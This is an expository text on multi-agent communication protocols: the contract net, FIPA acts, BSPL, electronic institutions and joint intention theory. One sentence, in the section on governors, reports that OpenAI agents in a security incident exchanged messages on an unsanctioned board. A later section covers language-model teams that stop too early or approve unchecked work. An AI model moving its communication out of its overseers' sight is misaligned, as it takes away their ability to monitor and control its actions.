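The marketplace can penalize a cheating seller it cannot find by keeping a deposit. On a €4,000 payment, a €500 deposit would still leave the seller €3,500 ahead, so the deposit would have to be at least as large as the payment, or the marketplace would have to hold the payment until the van arrives. Courts can also reach the seller's owner if the marketplace verified the owner's identity at registration. Without these safeguards, buyers can protect themselves by refusing to pay newcomers in advance, but they will then turn away honest new sellers along with returning cheats.

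## Rules on who may say what to whom, and in what order

An interaction protocol can stop some messages before anyone acts on them, because a program can check the protocol's rules on roles and order from the messages alone. Deposits and bans, by contrast, deal with a dishonest message after it has caused harm.

### The contract net

The usual example is the contract net, a way for programs to hand out tasks. Reid Smith published it in 1980 and developed it with Randall Davis. One agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first agent chooses among the bids. FIPA (2002) standardised a version with added messages for rejection and confirmation.

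Suppose a shop wants a crate moved to dock 3 and contacts five couriers. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The shop sends each courier a *cfp*, or call for proposals, which describes the job and gives a deadline for replies in the `reply-by` field.
2. Each courier answers with *propose*, stating its price and other terms, or with *refuse*.
3. After the deadline, the shop compares the proposals and sends each bidder *accept-proposal* or *reject-proposal*. It may accept one, several or none.
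4. A courier whose proposal the shop has accepted does the job and reports with an *inform*, or sends *failure* if it could not do it.

The deadline keeps the shop from waiting forever for a courier that never replies. If a proposal arrives late, the shop automatically rejects it and gives lateness as the reason.

Proposals are binding, so a courier is committed to doing the job once the shop accepts. The protocol thus gives *propose* a stronger meaning than FIPA's act library does, which defines it only as a report of what the sender will intend. But any agent may answer any message with *not-understood*, and FIPA notes that this may end the exchange and void the commitments made in it. A courier that regrets a low bid could therefore try to get out of the job by claiming not to have understood the acceptance.

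### The contract net as a state machine

A state machine lists the states an exchange can be in and the messages that move it from one state to the next. For the shop and a single courier, the contract net looks like this:

| State | Message | From | To | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *cfp* | Shop | Courier | Called |
| Called | *refuse* | Courier | Shop | End |
| Called | *propose* | Courier | Shop | Bid |
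| Bid | *reject-proposal* | Shop | Courier | End |
| Bid | *accept-proposal* | Shop | Courier | Hired |
| Hired | *inform* (job done) | Courier | Shop | End |
| Hired | *failure* | Courier | Shop | End |

If the table has no row for a message in the current state, the message is out of turn. For example, a courier can't report the job as done while the exchange is in the state Bid. Programmers often implement protocols as finite state machines like this. JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*, a ready-made component for the shop's side, is one, and the programmer adds code to handle the replies. The newer A2A protocol also assigns a state to each task.

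Each agent runs its own copy of the machine. The sender's copy changes state when it sends a message and the receiver's copy when the message arrives, so the two copies are briefly in different states. This causes no problem as long as only one agent may send next, as is the case in every state in the table.

However, FIPA also lets the shop cancel at any point, so both agents may send messages at the same time. Suppose the courier delivers the crate and sends its report just as the shop sends *cancel*. The courier's copy has already reached End, where the table has no row for a cancellation. According to its own copy, the shop is waiting for an answer to the cancellation, but it receives a delivery report.

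FIPA's rules make it easy to confuse a reply to the cancellation with a report on the delivery. A cancellation has the same `conversation-id` as the exchange it cancels, and the courier confirms it with an *inform* or sends *failure* if it could not cancel. A shop program that checks only the message type and the `conversation-id` will mistake a delivery report for a confirmed cancellation, and may refuse to pay. It will also mistake a breakdown report for a failed cancellation, and treat the crate as still on its way.

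A more careful program could avoid both mistakes by reading the content of the message. But it still couldn't tell whether the courier had delivered the crate before seeing the cancellation. A courier that has done nothing could send a delivery report and claim that the messages crossed.

FIPA acknowledges that it does not address asynchrony (messages taking time to arrive) or the effects of cancelling. It describes its protocols as patterns for simple interactions that developers will almost certainly have to elaborate.

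Some protocol languages avoid crossed messages by assuming they can't happen. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2020) compares five languages, including one based on state machines that assumes synchronous communication. The sender and receiver take each step together, so they can't be in different states. This is hard to arrange over the internet without making agents wait for each other. Another language, Scribble, assumes only that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. That would not help with the cancellation, because the two messages travel in opposite directions.

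Chopra and colleagues propose two tests for a protocol. An agent should be able to tell from its own message history whether it may send the next message, and receiving a correctly sent message should never be an error. The state machine with cancellation fails the second test because the courier sends its report correctly and the shop has no correct way to receive it.

### What protocol engineers found wrong with FIPA

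Protocol engineering means specifying machine communication precisely enough to verify a protocol before building it. FIPA drew its interaction protocols in AUML, adapted from the UML diagrams that software designers use. Poslad points out that machines can't interpret the meaning of AUML diagrams. FIPA defined the communicative acts in modal logic and the message format as plain syntax, and no common model links these three layers. A developer therefore can't easily check that a *query* message has a variable to hold the answer it requests.

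Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) argue in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* that without a formal model, nobody can prove that a FIPA protocol has desirable properties or check whether a message respects it. They also object that a handful of standard protocols can't serve the variety of systems that people might build. The nine researchers in the earlier collection by Chopra and colleagues disagreed about much else but agreed that FIPA's semantics does not suit protocols in open settings.

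The complaint about checking messages is slightly too strong, since a toolkit such as JADE can compare messages with its own state machine. But that machine is based on one programmer's reading of a diagram, which another toolkit's programmer might read differently, particularly for cancellations, and the standard would not show which reading was correct. The obvious remedy is to describe every layer in one rich formal language, but Poslad says this would make messages slower to process.

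### Order without a list of steps

In the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), designers specify what information each message needs and what information it produces (Singh 2011, *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*). They don't specify the order of messages, which follows from these requirements because an agent can't use information it doesn't have yet.

The code below adapts Singh's protocol for ordering goods to the contract net:

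```
Contract-Net {
  role Shop, Courier
  parameter out ID key, out task, out bid, out award, out result

  Shop -> Courier: cfp[out ID, out task]

  Courier -> Shop: propose[in ID, in task, out bid]
  Courier -> Shop: refuse[in ID, in task, out bid, out award, out result]

  Shop -> Courier: accept[in ID, in bid, out award]
  Shop -> Courier: reject[in ID, in bid, out award, out result]

  Courier -> Shop: done[in ID, in award, out result]
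  Courier -> Shop: failure[in ID, in award, out result]
}
```

The parameters are like blanks on a form. An agent may send a message if it knows the value of every `in` parameter and does not yet know the value of any `out` parameter. It fills in the `out` parameters by sending the message. `ID` is the key, so each parameter can have only one value for a given `ID`. An agent may receive a message at any time.

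At the start, the courier knows nothing, so it can't send any message. The *cfp* gives it an `ID` and a `task`, and it may then propose or refuse, but not both, because each message fills in `bid`. It can't yet report the job as done, because it doesn't know `award`. If the shop accepts the bid, the courier learns `award` and may send *done* or *failure*. If the shop rejects the bid, the courier learns both `award` and `result`, so it can send neither. A courier that refuses completes the exchange by filling in all the remaining blanks, for example with "none".

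This allows the same exchanges as the state machine, but the agents don't need to agree on a current state. In Singh's *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols*, each agent acts on local knowledge alone.

### Safety and liveness

A BSPL protocol can still be badly designed. A protocol is safe if no exchange can produce two values for the same parameter, as would happen if two agents each filled it in without knowing the other had. It is live if every exchange can continue until all the parameters listed at the top have values.

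In the contract net, either agent may fill in `result`, but never both in the same exchange. The shop can fill it in only by rejecting a proposal. The courier can fill it in by refusing, which rules out a proposal, or by reporting on the job, which it may do only after the shop has accepted. The other parameters pass the same check, so the protocol is safe. It is also live, because at every point before completion some agent can send a message or a message is in transit.

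Now suppose a designer lets the shop cancel a job that it has awarded:

```
Shop -> Courier: cancel[in ID, in award, out result]
```

The shop may send this after accepting, while the courier may send *done*. If the messages cross, `result` has two values and the protocol is unsafe. The designer can discover this from the text of the protocol, before any crate is in dispute. One repair is to make the cancellation a request and leave the result to the courier:

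```
Shop -> Courier: cancel[in ID, in award, nil result, out withdrawal]
```

The marker `nil` means the sender must not know the parameter's value, so the shop can't cancel once it knows the result. A courier that receives the cancellation in time sends *failure* and gives the cancellation as the reason. If the messages cross, both agents record that the courier reported a delivery and the shop asked to withdraw. Their records don't show whether the courier really delivered the crate or who should pay.

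Deadlines raise the same difficulty. If the shop could fill in `bid` for a courier that had not replied in time, the courier's real bid might already be on its way. The designer can avoid this by letting the shop decide how to handle the deadline. When the time is up, the shop chooses among the bids it has and rejects late ones, as FIPA prescribes. An exchange with a courier that never replies stays incomplete. Liveness guarantees only that an exchange can be completed, so other rules have to deal with agents that stop replying.

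The code covers one courier at a time. To contact five, the shop can start five exchanges, each with its own `ID`. *Splee* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2017) extends BSPL so that one message can go to several agents.

### Tools for checking and running protocols

The 2025 toolsuite includes a program called Tango that checks BSPL protocols for safety and liveness. Chopra and colleagues demonstrate it on a purchase with three messages:

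| Message | Sender | `in` parameters | `out` parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Request* | Buyer | None | `ID`, `item` |
| *Shipment* | Seller | `ID`, `item` | `status` |
| *Payment* | Buyer | `ID`, `item` | `paid` |

After the request, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship in either order or at the same time. If the payment arrives before the request, the seller can still ship, because the payment includes the `ID` and the item. The messages can be sent and received in 12 complete sequences. Tango treats these as variants of a single case and checks only that one, so it stays fast even when the number of possible exchanges grows exponentially. It found the protocol safe and live in about a millisecond per property.

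Chopra and colleagues then changed `status` to `paid` in the *Shipment* message. Tango found that the new version was not live, since no message fills in `status`, and gave an example of an exchange that gets stuck. It also found the version unsafe, because the seller and the buyer can both fill in `paid`, the seller by shipping and the buyer by paying.

Another tool, Kiko, helps programmers write agents that follow a protocol. An adapter sits between the agent's decision-making and the network, records every message, and offers the agent partly completed forms for the messages it may send next. Suppose a buyer has requested figs and jam and has paid for the figs. The adapter offers forms for paying for the jam and for making a new request, but not for paying for the figs again. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) proved that Kiko's programming model permits every exchange a protocol allows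 and no others. Kiko doesn't need a network that delivers messages reliably or in order.

Mandrake, a third tool, handles messages that fail to arrive. A seller that has shipped the goods and received no payment can't tell whether the payment is late or the buyer never sent it. With Mandrake, the programmer can have the seller send up to five daily reminders. The reminders are useful in both cases, but they don't help the seller tell whether the buyer is lying when it says the payment is on its way.

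Chopra and colleagues rate these three tools as stable. They rate two others as beta and one as alpha, and these less mature tools include those that work out the state of commitments from the message record. The evaluation consists of worked examples with running times for the verification. It includes no trial with outside developers and no comparison of how often agents make errors with and without the tools. In the purchase example, Tango found a planted error in a very small protocol, but the timings are weak evidence of how it would perform on large ones.

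### One lie that the information rules catch

Singh argues that a protocol should not directly restrict the values of its parameters, because whether an agent can meet such a restriction depends on how its owner built it. He puts these restrictions in a separate layer of meaning, usually made up of commitments. In the contract net, a *propose* could commit the courier to moving the crate if the shop accepts. The protocol itself allows any `bid`, including one that misstates the courier's costs.

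It does restrict repeated values, however. A parameter has only one value per exchange, so if the courier bids €9, the shop's *accept* must contain the same `bid` of €9, and the shop can't accept the job "at €7 as agreed". This rules out misquoting, as long as the message repeats the original parameter.

The protection disappears if the designer uses two parameters where one would do. Singh gives a protocol for forwarding information in which the messenger receives `original` and sends `copy`. Nothing in the protocol makes the two equal, and Singh leaves that requirement to the layer of meaning. Under a protocol like this, a broker between the shop and the couriers could receive a bid of €7 and pass it on as €9. If both messages used `bid`, changing the figure would break the rules, but the shop could detect this only by seeing what the courier had sent.

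Someone also has to run these checks. In the 2020 design by Chopra and colleagues, each agent contains a protocol filter that discards any message its reasoning component is not allowed to send. This protects a firm from its own programming errors, but a dishonest firm can remove the filter because it runs on the firm's own computer. The receiver can check incoming messages against its own records, but it has no record of what the sender told others.

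### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution takes control of the filter away from the agent's owner. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues describe such institutions as the computational counterpart of the conventional institutions that coordinate people. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built software that can run any institution specified with their design tool, ISLANDER. They expected agents from many designers to take part, some of them fraudulent, so they did not rely on the agents to follow the rules.

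An institution consists of scenes, which are meetings with their own protocols. A scene has the following parts:

```
R              the roles in the scene
CL             the communication language
W, w0, Wf      the states, the initial state and the final states
WA_r, WE_r     the states in which role r may enter or leave
Θ, λ           the arrows between states and their labels
min, Max       the fewest and most agents allowed in each role
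```

The label on an arrow is either a timeout or a message pattern that specifies the sender, receiver and content. The scene is a state machine like the table above, with added rules for joining and leaving. Agents move between scenes along fixed routes that depend on their roles. In an example market by Esteva and colleagues, traders gather in a meeting room. Once enough of them want to trade the same goods, a trade manager opens a trading room, which they enter as buyers or sellers.

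Agents in an institution never send messages to each other directly. The institution attaches a component called a governor to each agent, and every message has to pass through it. For the contract net, this works in four steps:

1. The courier's agent gives its governor a message, such as a report that the job is done.
2. The governor compares the message with the current state of the scene. The message must match the label on an arrow leading out of that state.
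3. It also checks any constraints attached to the arrow, which may refer to what agents have said earlier in the scene.
4. If the message passes, the institution updates the state and the message takes effect. Otherwise, the governor blocks it.

This gives the exchange one official state. If the shop's cancellation and the courier's report cross in transit, the institution can process one first and check the other against the new state. The institution also determines when a deadline has passed. Under FIPA's rules, a shop that wants to hire a friend's firm could reject a courier's cheaper bid as late, and the courier could not prove it was on time. In an electronic institution, the timeout is part of the scene, so the shop can't falsely claim that the bid arrived late.

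Constraints can also hold an agent to its announced rules. Esteva and colleagues describe an auction in which buyers may accept only the lowest offer. If a shop had promised the job to the cheapest courier, a similar constraint would make it keep its promise, whereas BSPL leaves the choice of courier to the shop.

Using a governor has drawbacks. Chopra and colleagues argue that a protocol can be fully and correctly implemented only in the agents, and that the network between them should remain general. A network that filters messages has to contain the details of every application. Its operator also sees all the bids, and the participants have to trust it not to favour anyone. Filters in their own agents are probably enough for firms that cooperate, but firms that expect each other to break the rules have more reason to accept an operator.

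### What a governor blocks and what it lets through

The table shows how governors would treat some dishonest or mistaken messages if the contract net ran as a scene with a governor for each agent.

| Message | What the governor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Courier reports the job as done before the shop has hired it | Out of turn | Blocked |
| A courier sends a rival an *accept-proposal* in the shop's place | Wrong role | Blocked |
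| A courier sends its price to a rival | Wrong receiver | Blocked |
| Courier refuses, saying that it has no van free, when it has three | Correct form, role and turn | Passed |
| Hired courier reports the job as done while the crate is still in the shop | Correct form, role and turn | Passed |

The last two messages pass because the governor has a record only of what agents have said within the institution, and no information about vans or crates. A designer could add a constraint requiring a receipt from dock 3, but then someone at the dock would have to issue honest receipts.

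Institutions can also impose obligations, which Esteva and colleagues call norms. In a simplified version of their notation, a norm for the courier might be:

```
done(bidding, accept(shop, courier))
   →  obl(courier, inform(courier, shop, delivered), delivery)
```

If the shop accepts the courier's bid in the bidding scene, the courier must inform the shop in the delivery scene that it has delivered the crate. Because the obligation is only to send this message, the institution removes it when the courier does so, whether or not the crate has moved. A dishonest courier can therefore meet the obligation by lying, while an honest courier whose van has broken down remains under it unless the designer has also provided for reports of failure.

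The governor also has no control over what agents do elsewhere. The courier that can't send its price to a rival through the institution can send it by email instead, and the two can agree on their bids before the scene opens. Chopra and colleagues require that a protocol fully specify how agents coordinate, with no side agreements about when to send a message. They mean this as a condition on good design, which the protocol can't make agents follow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident that July had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Rules on message order would not have applied there.

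## When an exchange has succeeded and when it must end

In the contract net's state machine, a courier's delivery report takes the exchange to End, whether or not the crate has moved. End is a terminal state, so the protocol allows no further messages. To judge whether the exchange should have ended there, we need to know what the agents were trying to achieve and what would entitle them to stop.

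### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specify how committed an agent is by stating when it can drop its goals. Their main tool is the persistent goal, which FIPA also used to define intention. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a version that includes the agent's reason for having the goal. In notation close to FIPA's:

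```
PGoal_x(p, q):   B_x ¬p  ∧  Goal_x ◇p,  and x keeps Goal_x ◇p
                 until  B_x p  ∨  B_x □¬p  ∨  B_x ¬q
```

`◇p` means that p will be true at some point, `□¬p` means that p will never be true, and q is the reason for wanting p. Suppose a courier wants crate 7 to be at dock 3 because a shop wants it there. The courier may stop once it believes that the crate has arrived, will never arrive, or is no longer wanted there by the shop. Only the courier's beliefs matter, so it may also stop if it has left the crate at the wrong dock but believes it is at dock 3.

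### The duty to report

Two agents that each have the same goal aren't necessarily working together. In an example from Levesque and colleagues, A drives ahead of B until B knows his way home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he must give up the goal, and nothing stops him from speeding away without telling B. Once B recognises the road, he may likewise pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, the convoy can break up if A makes a turn and B wrongly concludes that A has stopped leading him and makes other plans.

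It would not fix the problem to treat the two drivers as a single agent that keeps its goal until they mutually believe it is achieved or impossible. They mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. A driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible has to drop it before they mutually believe this, so under this definition the two would never have had a joint goal.

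Levesque and colleagues solve this by requiring only a weak goal of each member. Smith and Cohen use a version that includes the reason q:

```
WeakGoal_xy(p, q):   (¬B_x p   ∧  Goal_x ◇p)
                  ∨  (B_x p    ∧  Goal_x ◇MB_xy p)
                  ∨  (B_x □¬p  ∧  Goal_x ◇MB_xy □¬p)
                  ∨  (B_x ¬q   ∧  Goal_x ◇MB_xy ¬q)
```

`MB_xy` means that x and y mutually believe something. On the first line, x is still pursuing p. On the other lines, x has learned that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and now wants both agents to mutually believe this. Two agents with a joint persistent goal keep these weak goals until they reach that mutual belief. An agent that learns this may therefore stop working towards p, but it must tell the other before its commitment ends. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy that shares such a goal with ordinary traffic,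 where drivers coordinate by signs and rules without acting as a team.

So a courier that delivers the crate and tells nobody has not finished the job. Levesque and colleagues think this explains why contracts normally have concrete deliverables, and why a contract that only required somebody to think about something would be strange. The duty to tell the other party also makes it reasonable for an agent to keep working when it suspects that its partner has given up. Few joint projects would survive if everyone stopped at the first doubt, and an agent that continues may waste some effort but can count on its partner to tell it.

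If the shop suspects that the courier doesn't share its goal, the two have no joint commitment under this definition, even if the courier thinks they do. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their account provides no criteria for avoiding deception or recognising true commitment. The duty to report therefore applies to agents that already trust each other, and never to a dishonest courier.

### Understood, convinced, done

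Smith, Cohen and colleagues (1998), in *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, define each message as an attempt with two parts, a goal and a minimum result. The sender is committed only to the minimum result. Someone who asks another person to open a door doesn't have to keep asking after a refusal, but will ask again if the other person didn't hear.

"Success" can therefore mean three different things:

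- **The hearer understood the message.** The minimum result of an *inform* is, roughly, that the hearer takes the speaker to believe what it said.
- **The message convinced the hearer.** The goal of an *inform* is that both agents mutually believe its content.
- **The hearer did the task.** The goal of a request is that the hearer performs the action because the sender wants it done. A courier that moves the crate by accident does not fulfil the request.

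A false delivery report can succeed in both of the first two senses while the crate is still in the shop. A shop that acknowledges the courier's report may still doubt it, because Smith and colleagues define an acknowledgement as informing the sender that the receiver believes the sender believes its own message.

### One request and its endings

Smith and colleagues applied the theory to KAoS, an agent system developed by Jeffrey Bradshaw and others. KAoS controls conversations with ready-made patterns called conversation policies. In *What Is a Conversation Policy?*, Greaves, Holmback and Bradshaw describe these more generally as declarative specifications that govern how agents use a communication language. Smith and colleagues wanted designers to be able to prove that a conversation can really end in a state marked as final, by checking whether the agents have any commitments left.

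The same test shows how a request can end. When the shop asks the courier to deliver the crate, it publicly takes on a persistent weak goal, so it must notify the courier if it changes its mind, even before the courier has answered. Smith and colleagues point out that FIPA's *request* creates no such duty. If the courier accepts, the two have a joint goal. In the theory, this acceptance is a CONFIRM, which corresponds to FIPA's *agree*, not its *confirm*.

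Smith and Cohen traced most of the endings below through Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's diagram of requests. The ending in which delivery proves impossible follows from the definition of a weak goal.

| Ending | Messages after the request | Why no commitment remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Courier refuses | The courier never took on the goal, and the shop can no longer expect it to |
| Withdrawn | Courier accepts; shop says it no longer wants the delivery | The courier's goal depended on the shop's wish |
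| Reneged | Courier accepts, then says it will not deliver | Both know that the courier has dropped the goal |
| Impossible | Courier accepts, then reports that delivery is impossible; shop agrees | Both believe that the crate can never arrive |
| Done | Courier accepts, delivers and reports; shop agrees | Both believe that the crate has arrived |

A courier can also make a counteroffer, such as taking the crate to dock 2. Smith and Cohen analyse this as a refusal followed by a conditional commitment, so a counteroffer needs no new basic message type.

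A successful delivery takes two closing messages, the courier's report and the shop's agreement. Once the shop believes the report, neither needs to pursue the delivery any longer, but they don't yet mutually believe that it is done. The shop's agreement establishes that mutual belief. If the shop disagrees, the conversation returns to the state after acceptance, and the courier may deliver again or just repeat its report. The diagram sets no limit on how often this can happen.

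Reneging doesn't fit the theory well. An agent may drop a persistent goal only for three reasons, and a change of mind isn't one of them. Ideally, we would say that the courier violated the joint commitment, but Smith and Cohen admit that their model only lets us conclude that the commitment never existed. Under Singh's account of commitments, reneging does count as a violation.

The test also exposed an ambiguity in KAoS's policy for offers, which allowed the receiver to acknowledge, decline or stay silent. On one reading, the agent making the offer goes ahead unless the receiver declines, like a bystander who says "Let me help you" and opens the door for someone carrying packages. Neither agent then has to tell the other if its plans change. On the other reading, which KAoS implemented, silence counts as a refusal once a time limit has passed, so agents can ignore unwanted offers.

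If the receiver accepts, the policy has reached its final state, but the two agents still have to achieve their new joint goal and report on it. A system that archived the conversation at this point and discarded later messages about it would lose the delivery report.

These definitions cover two agents. In *Towards a formalism for conversation protocols using joint intention theory* (2002), Kumar, Huber and colleagues extended the approach to messages addressed to groups, which they thought neither KQML nor FIPA's language handled properly.

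### FIPA's closing messages

FIPA has no special message for completion, so a courier reports a finished job with an ordinary *inform*. Four other acts can end an exchange or part of one.

By sending a *refuse*, the courier tells the shop at once that it hasn't done the job and doesn't intend to, so the shop can ask somebody else.

The courier sends *failure* to report an attempt that didn't work. By the formal definition, the action was feasible and the courier intended it, but the courier has not done it and no longer intends to. FIPA's example doesn't clearly fit this definition. In it, an agent reports that it failed to open a file because no such file exists, but unless somebody had just deleted the file, opening it was never feasible.

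A *failure* also includes a statement that the sender gives as the reason. FIPA notes that its formal model doesn't express that the reason caused the failure, so the sender only has to believe the statement. A courier that forgot about the crate could therefore stay within the rules by truthfully adding that the motorway is closed and leaving the shop to draw the wrong conclusion.

An agent replies with *not-understood* to tell the sender that it could not interpret the message and that nothing has happened as a result. It may not recognise the vocabulary, for instance, or it may be following a protocol that called for a different message. The reply must include a reason, but FIPA doesn't guarantee that the other agent will understand the reason.

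When the shop sends *cancel*, it tells the courier only that it no longer intends the courier to do the job. To ask the courier to stop, the shop must send a separate request, so a courier that has already loaded the van may carry on without breaking any rule. FIPA also recommends *cancel* for ending a subscription, such as one to daily price updates, but concedes that the act's formal definition might not properly capture what ending a subscription means.

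FIPA does include something like a duty to report in its description of *request-when*, which asks an agent to act once some condition holds. An agent that has made this commitment and can no longer honour it should send a *refuse*. But the duty appears only in the English description, not in the formal model.

### When messages can go missing

Joint intention theory requires mutual belief before a team may disband, and agents usually reach it by sending messages. In the 1980s, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that agents cannot reach common knowledge, which is mutual belief in the strictest sense, by sending messages over a network that may lose them. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

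With knowledge defined as in Wooldridge's rule, as truth in every situation the agent can't distinguish from the actual one, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that, after some number of messages have arrived, the shop and the courier have common knowledge that the crate is at dock 3.
2. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived. Its own situation would be the same if the network had lost the message.
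3. When a fact is common knowledge, each agent knows that it is. The sender knows this, so it must also be true in the situation where the last message went missing.
4. One message fewer would therefore have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, so the fact must have been common knowledge before anyone sent anything.

The messages therefore cannot have created the common knowledge. Sending an acknowledgement, and then an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, does not solve the problem, because whoever sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived.

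Mutual belief is easier to reach than mutual knowledge because beliefs can be wrong. Two agents that assume every message arrives can reach it after one report and one reply. Smith and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and Levesque and colleagues assume that teammates can always reach the right mutual belief. On a real network, where messages can be lost, assuming that every message arrives will sometimes leave one agent sure that a job is closed while the other is still waiting.

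Most business doesn't need common knowledge. To get paid, a courier mainly needs the shop to know about the delivery, and the courier can confirm that the shop received its report with one acknowledgement. Sending several copies of the report makes it more likely that one arrives. If a network loses one message in a hundred at random, it will lose all three copies of a report only once in a million times.

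A timeout solves a different problem by letting an agent stop waiting when no message arrives. Levesque and colleagues note that the reason q can include an expiry date. Suppose a marketplace publishes a rule that every job lapses at noon on Friday. If the agents' clocks agree, neither needs a message to know at noon that the commitment is over. But the commitment lapses whether or not the crate has arrived. Similarly, the contract net's deadline for bids lets the shop move on without learning why a courier didn't reply.

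When a protocol assigns a meaning to silence, a lost message takes on that meaning. Under the KAoS offer policy, if the network loses an acceptance, the agent that made the offer records a refusal while the other agent expects help.

### Abusing the ending

A dishonest courier that wants to end an exchange early can falsely report that it has delivered the crate, which breaks the sincerity condition but not the rules on message order. In joint intention theory, the joint goal does not end until the shop agrees. The shop can therefore look at the dock first, but the lie works if it agrees without checking. Strictly, the joint goal then still exists, because the courier doesn't believe the crate has arrived and so the belief isn't mutual, but only the courier is in a position to know this.

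The courier could also claim that the job has become impossible, for example by reporting that its van has broken down when it has really found better-paid work. The theory releases an agent that believes its goal is impossible, so the false claim gets the courier out of the job with little consequence. A sincerity rule forbids the claim but is hard to enforce, while a commitment with a deadline puts the courier in violation even if its van really has broken down. If a designer adds an exception for breakdowns, a dishonest courier can again escape the job by lying about one, unless the exception requires evidence such as a garage's invoice.

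Stalling is harder to identify as dishonest. `◇p` requires only that p be true at some point, so a courier that puts off the job for a year can still have a persistent goal of delivering the crate. If it replies "I intend to deliver it" every week and means it, it hasn't lied. A deadline would make the stalling detectable.

The shop can also stall by denying every truthful report, if it pays only once it agrees that the crate has arrived. The protocol could limit the number of denials, much as designers of formal debates choose rules that provably end every debate. A limit would end the argument without settling who was right, so unless somebody inspects the dock, the designer has to choose which side to trust. Counting an unresolved job as undelivered lets a dishonest shop gain by disputing every report until it reaches the limit, while counting it as delivered lets a dishonest courier gain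 by repeating a false report.

### Language-model teams that stop too early or too late

Agents can also get endings wrong without any sign of dishonesty. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of teams of language-model agents working on coding, mathematics and general tasks across seven software frameworks. They closely analysed 150 of the records and derived 14 types of failure from them. After finding that a language model's labels agreed well with those of human annotators, they used the model to label the larger collection.

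Several of the failure types concern the end of a task. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, gives the figure for agents that didn't recognise when to stop, and Future AGI's *why do multi agent llm systems fail* gives the others:

| Failure | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognise that the task is complete | 12.4% |
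| Incorrect verification | A checking agent approves work that doesn't meet the requirements | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | The team doesn't properly check the final result | 8.2% |
| Premature termination | An agent declares the task done with parts of it unfinished | 6.2% |

On these figures, teams missed the end about twice as often as they stopped too soon. The percentages are approximate, and they are shares of all the failures found, not of all runs. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking such teams, omits the frequencies of individual failure types because they changed between revisions of the study. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same 12.4% and 6.2% for its own agents, but the exact match suggests that it repeated the earlier numbers, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. The models that Cemri and colleagues studied, including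 GPT-4 and Claude 3, are several generations old.

These teams shared a workspace and a program that coordinated them, whereas agents from different firms each have information that the others can't see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in that setting. One type is submitting a result while a request to another agent is still outstanding, which corresponds to premature termination in the classification by Cemri and colleagues. Another, which has no counterpart there, is confidently reporting that something is missing when it is not. The agent that receives such a report can't tell it from a deliberate false claim that the job is impossible.

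Teams can also end a discussion by agreeing too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds premature consensus and ignored corrections among the causes of failure in multi-round discussions. It examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often early agreement leads to one.

According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, runs that go wrong often finish without a hard error signal, and language models asked to judge the failures can disagree about the causes. A client that checks only whether a task has reached a terminal state, such as "completed" in the A2A protocol, would record many of these runs as successes.

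## Dialogue rules for asserting, challenging and conceding

A shop that doubts a delivery report can ask the courier how it knows, but FIPA's standard doesn't require the courier to answer. Dialogue games are rules for exchanging arguments, and they do require an agent to defend a claim when another agent challenges it. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, report that philosophers used such games to study fallacies. Computer scientists took them up partly because an agent using a general language like FIPA's has too many possible messages to choose from at each turn.

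### Commitment stores and types of dialogue

The commitment store, which the philosopher Charles Hamblin described in *Fallacies* (1970), is a public list of the statements a speaker has made. A speaker who has to stay consistent may add a statement only if it doesn't contradict the rest of the list. Hamblin wrote that the store "need not correspond with his real beliefs", so anyone with the record can check whether a speaker has contradicted itself without knowing what the speaker believes. A statement in the store also differs from a social commitment to do something, such as deliver a van by Friday, because the speaker owes either an argument for the statement or a withdrawal.

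Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), sorted dialogues by what the participants know at the start and what they want. Four of their six types matter most here:

| Type | Situation | Example from a van sale |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One participant asks something it thinks the other knows | The buyer asks whether the gearbox is sound |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer, and they look for it together | Both try to work out why the van uses so much oil |
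| Persuasion | One participant wants the other to accept a claim | The seller argues that the gearbox is sound |
| Negotiation | They divide something scarce | They settle the price |

The other two types are deliberation, in which participants decide what to do, and eristic dialogue, in which they quarrel. Most real conversations mix several types. McBurney and Parsons add that only participants have goals, and that these may not match the apparent purpose of the dialogue. A buyer may open a negotiation only to learn the seller's price, or to delay a sale to someone else, without breaking any of the dialogue's rules.

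### The parts of a game

McBurney and Parsons divide the specification of a game into seven parts:

- **Opening rules** state when a dialogue begins.
- **Permitted moves** are the messages available, such as asserting, challenging and retracting.
- **Combination rules for moves** state when a move is allowed or compulsory. A game may, for example, forbid a speaker to assert a statement and later its negation without first retracting the original.
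- **Commitment rules** state how each move changes the stores.
- **Combination rules for commitments** settle what happens when entries in a store conflict.
- **Turn-taking rules** state who may speak when.
- **Closing rules** state when the dialogue ends.

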